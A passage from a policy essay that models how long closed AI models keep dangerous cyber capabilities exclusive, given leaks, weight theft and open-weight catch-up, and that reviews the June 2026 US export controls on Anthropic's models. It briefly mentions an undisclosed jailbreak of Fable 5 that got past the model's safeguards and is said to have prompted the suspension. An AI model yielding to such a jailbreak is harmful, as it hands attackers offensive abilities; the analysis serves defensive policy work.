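With *L* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, the developer can expect to keep the capability exclusive for 0.49 years. Raising the leak rate tenfold, to *r* = 1, shortens that period only to 0.39 years, because an open model usually arrives before a leak does.

| Time until an open model catches up | 0.1 leaks a year | 0.3 leaks a year | 1 leak a year |
|---|---|---|---|
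| 4 months | 3.9 months | 3.8 months | 3.4 months |
| 6 months | 5.9 months | 5.6 months | 4.7 months |
| 4 years | 40 months | 28 months | 12 months |

Leaks matter much more if nobody else can catch up for a long time. At 0.3 leaks a year, leaks shorten a four-year lead to an expected 2.3 years, a loss of about 20 months. As a rough rule, leaks become a serious limit when the leak rate multiplied by the length of the lead (*r* × *L*) approaches 1. For a six-month lead, that would take two public leaks a year. LLaMA and Miqu leaked after their developers had given copies to outsiders, but there is no known public leak of the closed weights of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

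The lag is probably about half a year for cyber capabilities, though estimates vary with the test:

- Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI put it at four months, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October estimate for cyber capabilities was six to seven months.
- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the cyber gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten.
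- CAISI, its American counterpart, found the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.
- *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

The last result suggests that developers of open models may be tuning them to well-known tests. If so, the lower estimates understate how long these models take to catch up. The two government institutes also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its planned open-weight release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest closed models. But even if open models lag by ten months, their catching up matters more than leaks, unless leaks are very frequent.

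A state's secret theft doesn't affect the calculation unless the state then shares or loses its copy, because until then the theft doesn't give criminals the model. If a state steals the model on the first day and passes it on or loses it at a rate of *q* a year, the file can also reach the public through the state, so *r* + *q* replaces *r* in the formula. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before losing it, which would suggest a *q* of about 0.2. With *r* = 0.1 and a six-month lag, the expected period falls from 5.9 months to 5.6, a loss of about nine days.

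EternalBlue is a single example, and the true rate for weights could be very different. But *q* would have to be extreme for theft to make restrictions pointless. To cut the period to one month, the state would have to share or lose its copy within about a month on average, which seems unlikely for a government that had spent years planning the theft.

Averages can hide a serious risk, however. At 0.1 leaks a year, there is about a 5% chance of a leak within six months. A government might accept that risk for a tool that helps criminals write scams, but not for one that could help someone start a pandemic. Nevo made the related point that a model that can do something terrible remains dangerous after a better one comes out.

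The lag between closed and open models also varies by capability. Developers of open models could filter dangerous biology out of their training data or decide not to publish a model that has learned it. An open model might then match a closed one at programming within six months but at weapons biology only after four years. In that case, a leak would be the main way for the dangerous capability to spread, and protecting the weights would matter far more than the average lag suggests. The same would be true if a developer used AI to speed up its own research and pulled well ahead of everyone else.

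Delay is useful only if defenders use the time. Suppose they fix half the remaining vulnerable computers every two months. Then 50% are still vulnerable after two months, and 12.5% after six. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for this kind of preparation. The need for it grew sharply in April 2026, when UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

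### Which restrictions still work after a theft?

The answer depends on whom each restriction is meant to stop. A theft that a state keeps secret defeats a measure aimed at that state and leaves most others working:

| Measure | Mainly meant to stop | After one state secretly steals the weights | After the weights become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to vetted organisations only | Attackers, while defenders repair their software | Works, except against that state and anyone it helps | Fails |
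| Refusing customers in certain countries | Companies and agencies there | Fails against agencies with the copy, but may still hold back companies | Fails |
| Controls on exporting advanced chips | Rival states | Still limit how widely the thief can run the model | Still limit large-scale use |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Anyone trying to make a pathogen | Works | Works |

DNA screening does not restrict AI, and its row shows why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures of this kind. But it protects against only one kind of harm, and there is no comparable check on people who send phishing emails.

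Vetted release works best against the people it is meant to keep out. A Chinese or Russian agency with a stolen copy of Mythos Preview could have attacked while Anthropic's partners were still fixing their software, but the fixes would have protected people from that agency too. The possibility of theft therefore made those repairs more urgent.

Access restrictions can hinder malicious users as well as honest ones, even after a state has stolen the weights. A would-be terrorist can ignore a licensing rule, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but still has to find a copy of the weights. If only the developer and a foreign intelligence service have copies, the rule has kept the weights from the terrorist. Restrictions still burden honest users, though, and a badly designed one can burden them heavily while providing little protection.

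### What did the June 2026 export controls achieve?

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from accessing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it had to cut off everyone. Rozenshtein describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

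The US government reportedly ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, rather than stolen weights. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated it and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He compared the result of the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic answered that the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak.

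If Anthropic was right, anyone could already get the abilities in question elsewhere, so *L* in the delay formula was zero and the order delayed no one. The order might have kept a real advantage from foreign attackers for up to half a year if Sacks was right. Both had reasons to describe the jailbreak as they did, and neither published enough evidence to settle the matter.

Even on Sacks's account, nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous. The order did not mention American criminals and could not stop a state that already had the weights. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that it excluded allied countries' cyber defenders and foreign employees of American companies. Rozenshtein noted that a ban covering Anthropic's own foreign staff might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Such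 a ban could slightly reduce the risk of insider theft, although American employees can also take bribes.

On 26 June the government let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the government's letter, which said that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. This restriction was more sensible because it selected users by institution instead of nationality and gave defenders access before the general public. It lasted four days, until the department reviewed its security concerns and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The 18 days of controls may have been useful if Anthropic improved its safeguards in that time, but they were too short for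 defenders to fix much of the world's vulnerable software.

The harm may last longer. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the order gave other countries a reason not to build their future on American AI. A foreign company that avoided American AI for this reason might move to a free Chinese model, which no American developer can monitor or switch off. A restriction that drives honest users to open-weight models could also strengthen the developers who are catching up, shortening the delay it was meant to protect.

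Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law to restrict access to Anthropic's models unprecedented, because it covered merely using a model. But the government had no export listing specifically for model weights, which are what a spy would want to steal. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Trump administration had rescinded a rule in May 2025 that would have added one. A listing would not have stopped a spy, but it might have made companies more careful about where they kept copies.

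The order also seemed to conflict with the president's policy. Earlier that month he had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models, and the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the Commerce Department had imposed it anyway. The Center for American Progress now says the government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models is in effect a licensing system. The Next Web reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models. It can therefore delay the release of a dangerous capability only until an open developer matches it, which at the current pace would take about half a year even if no state ever stole a model's weights.
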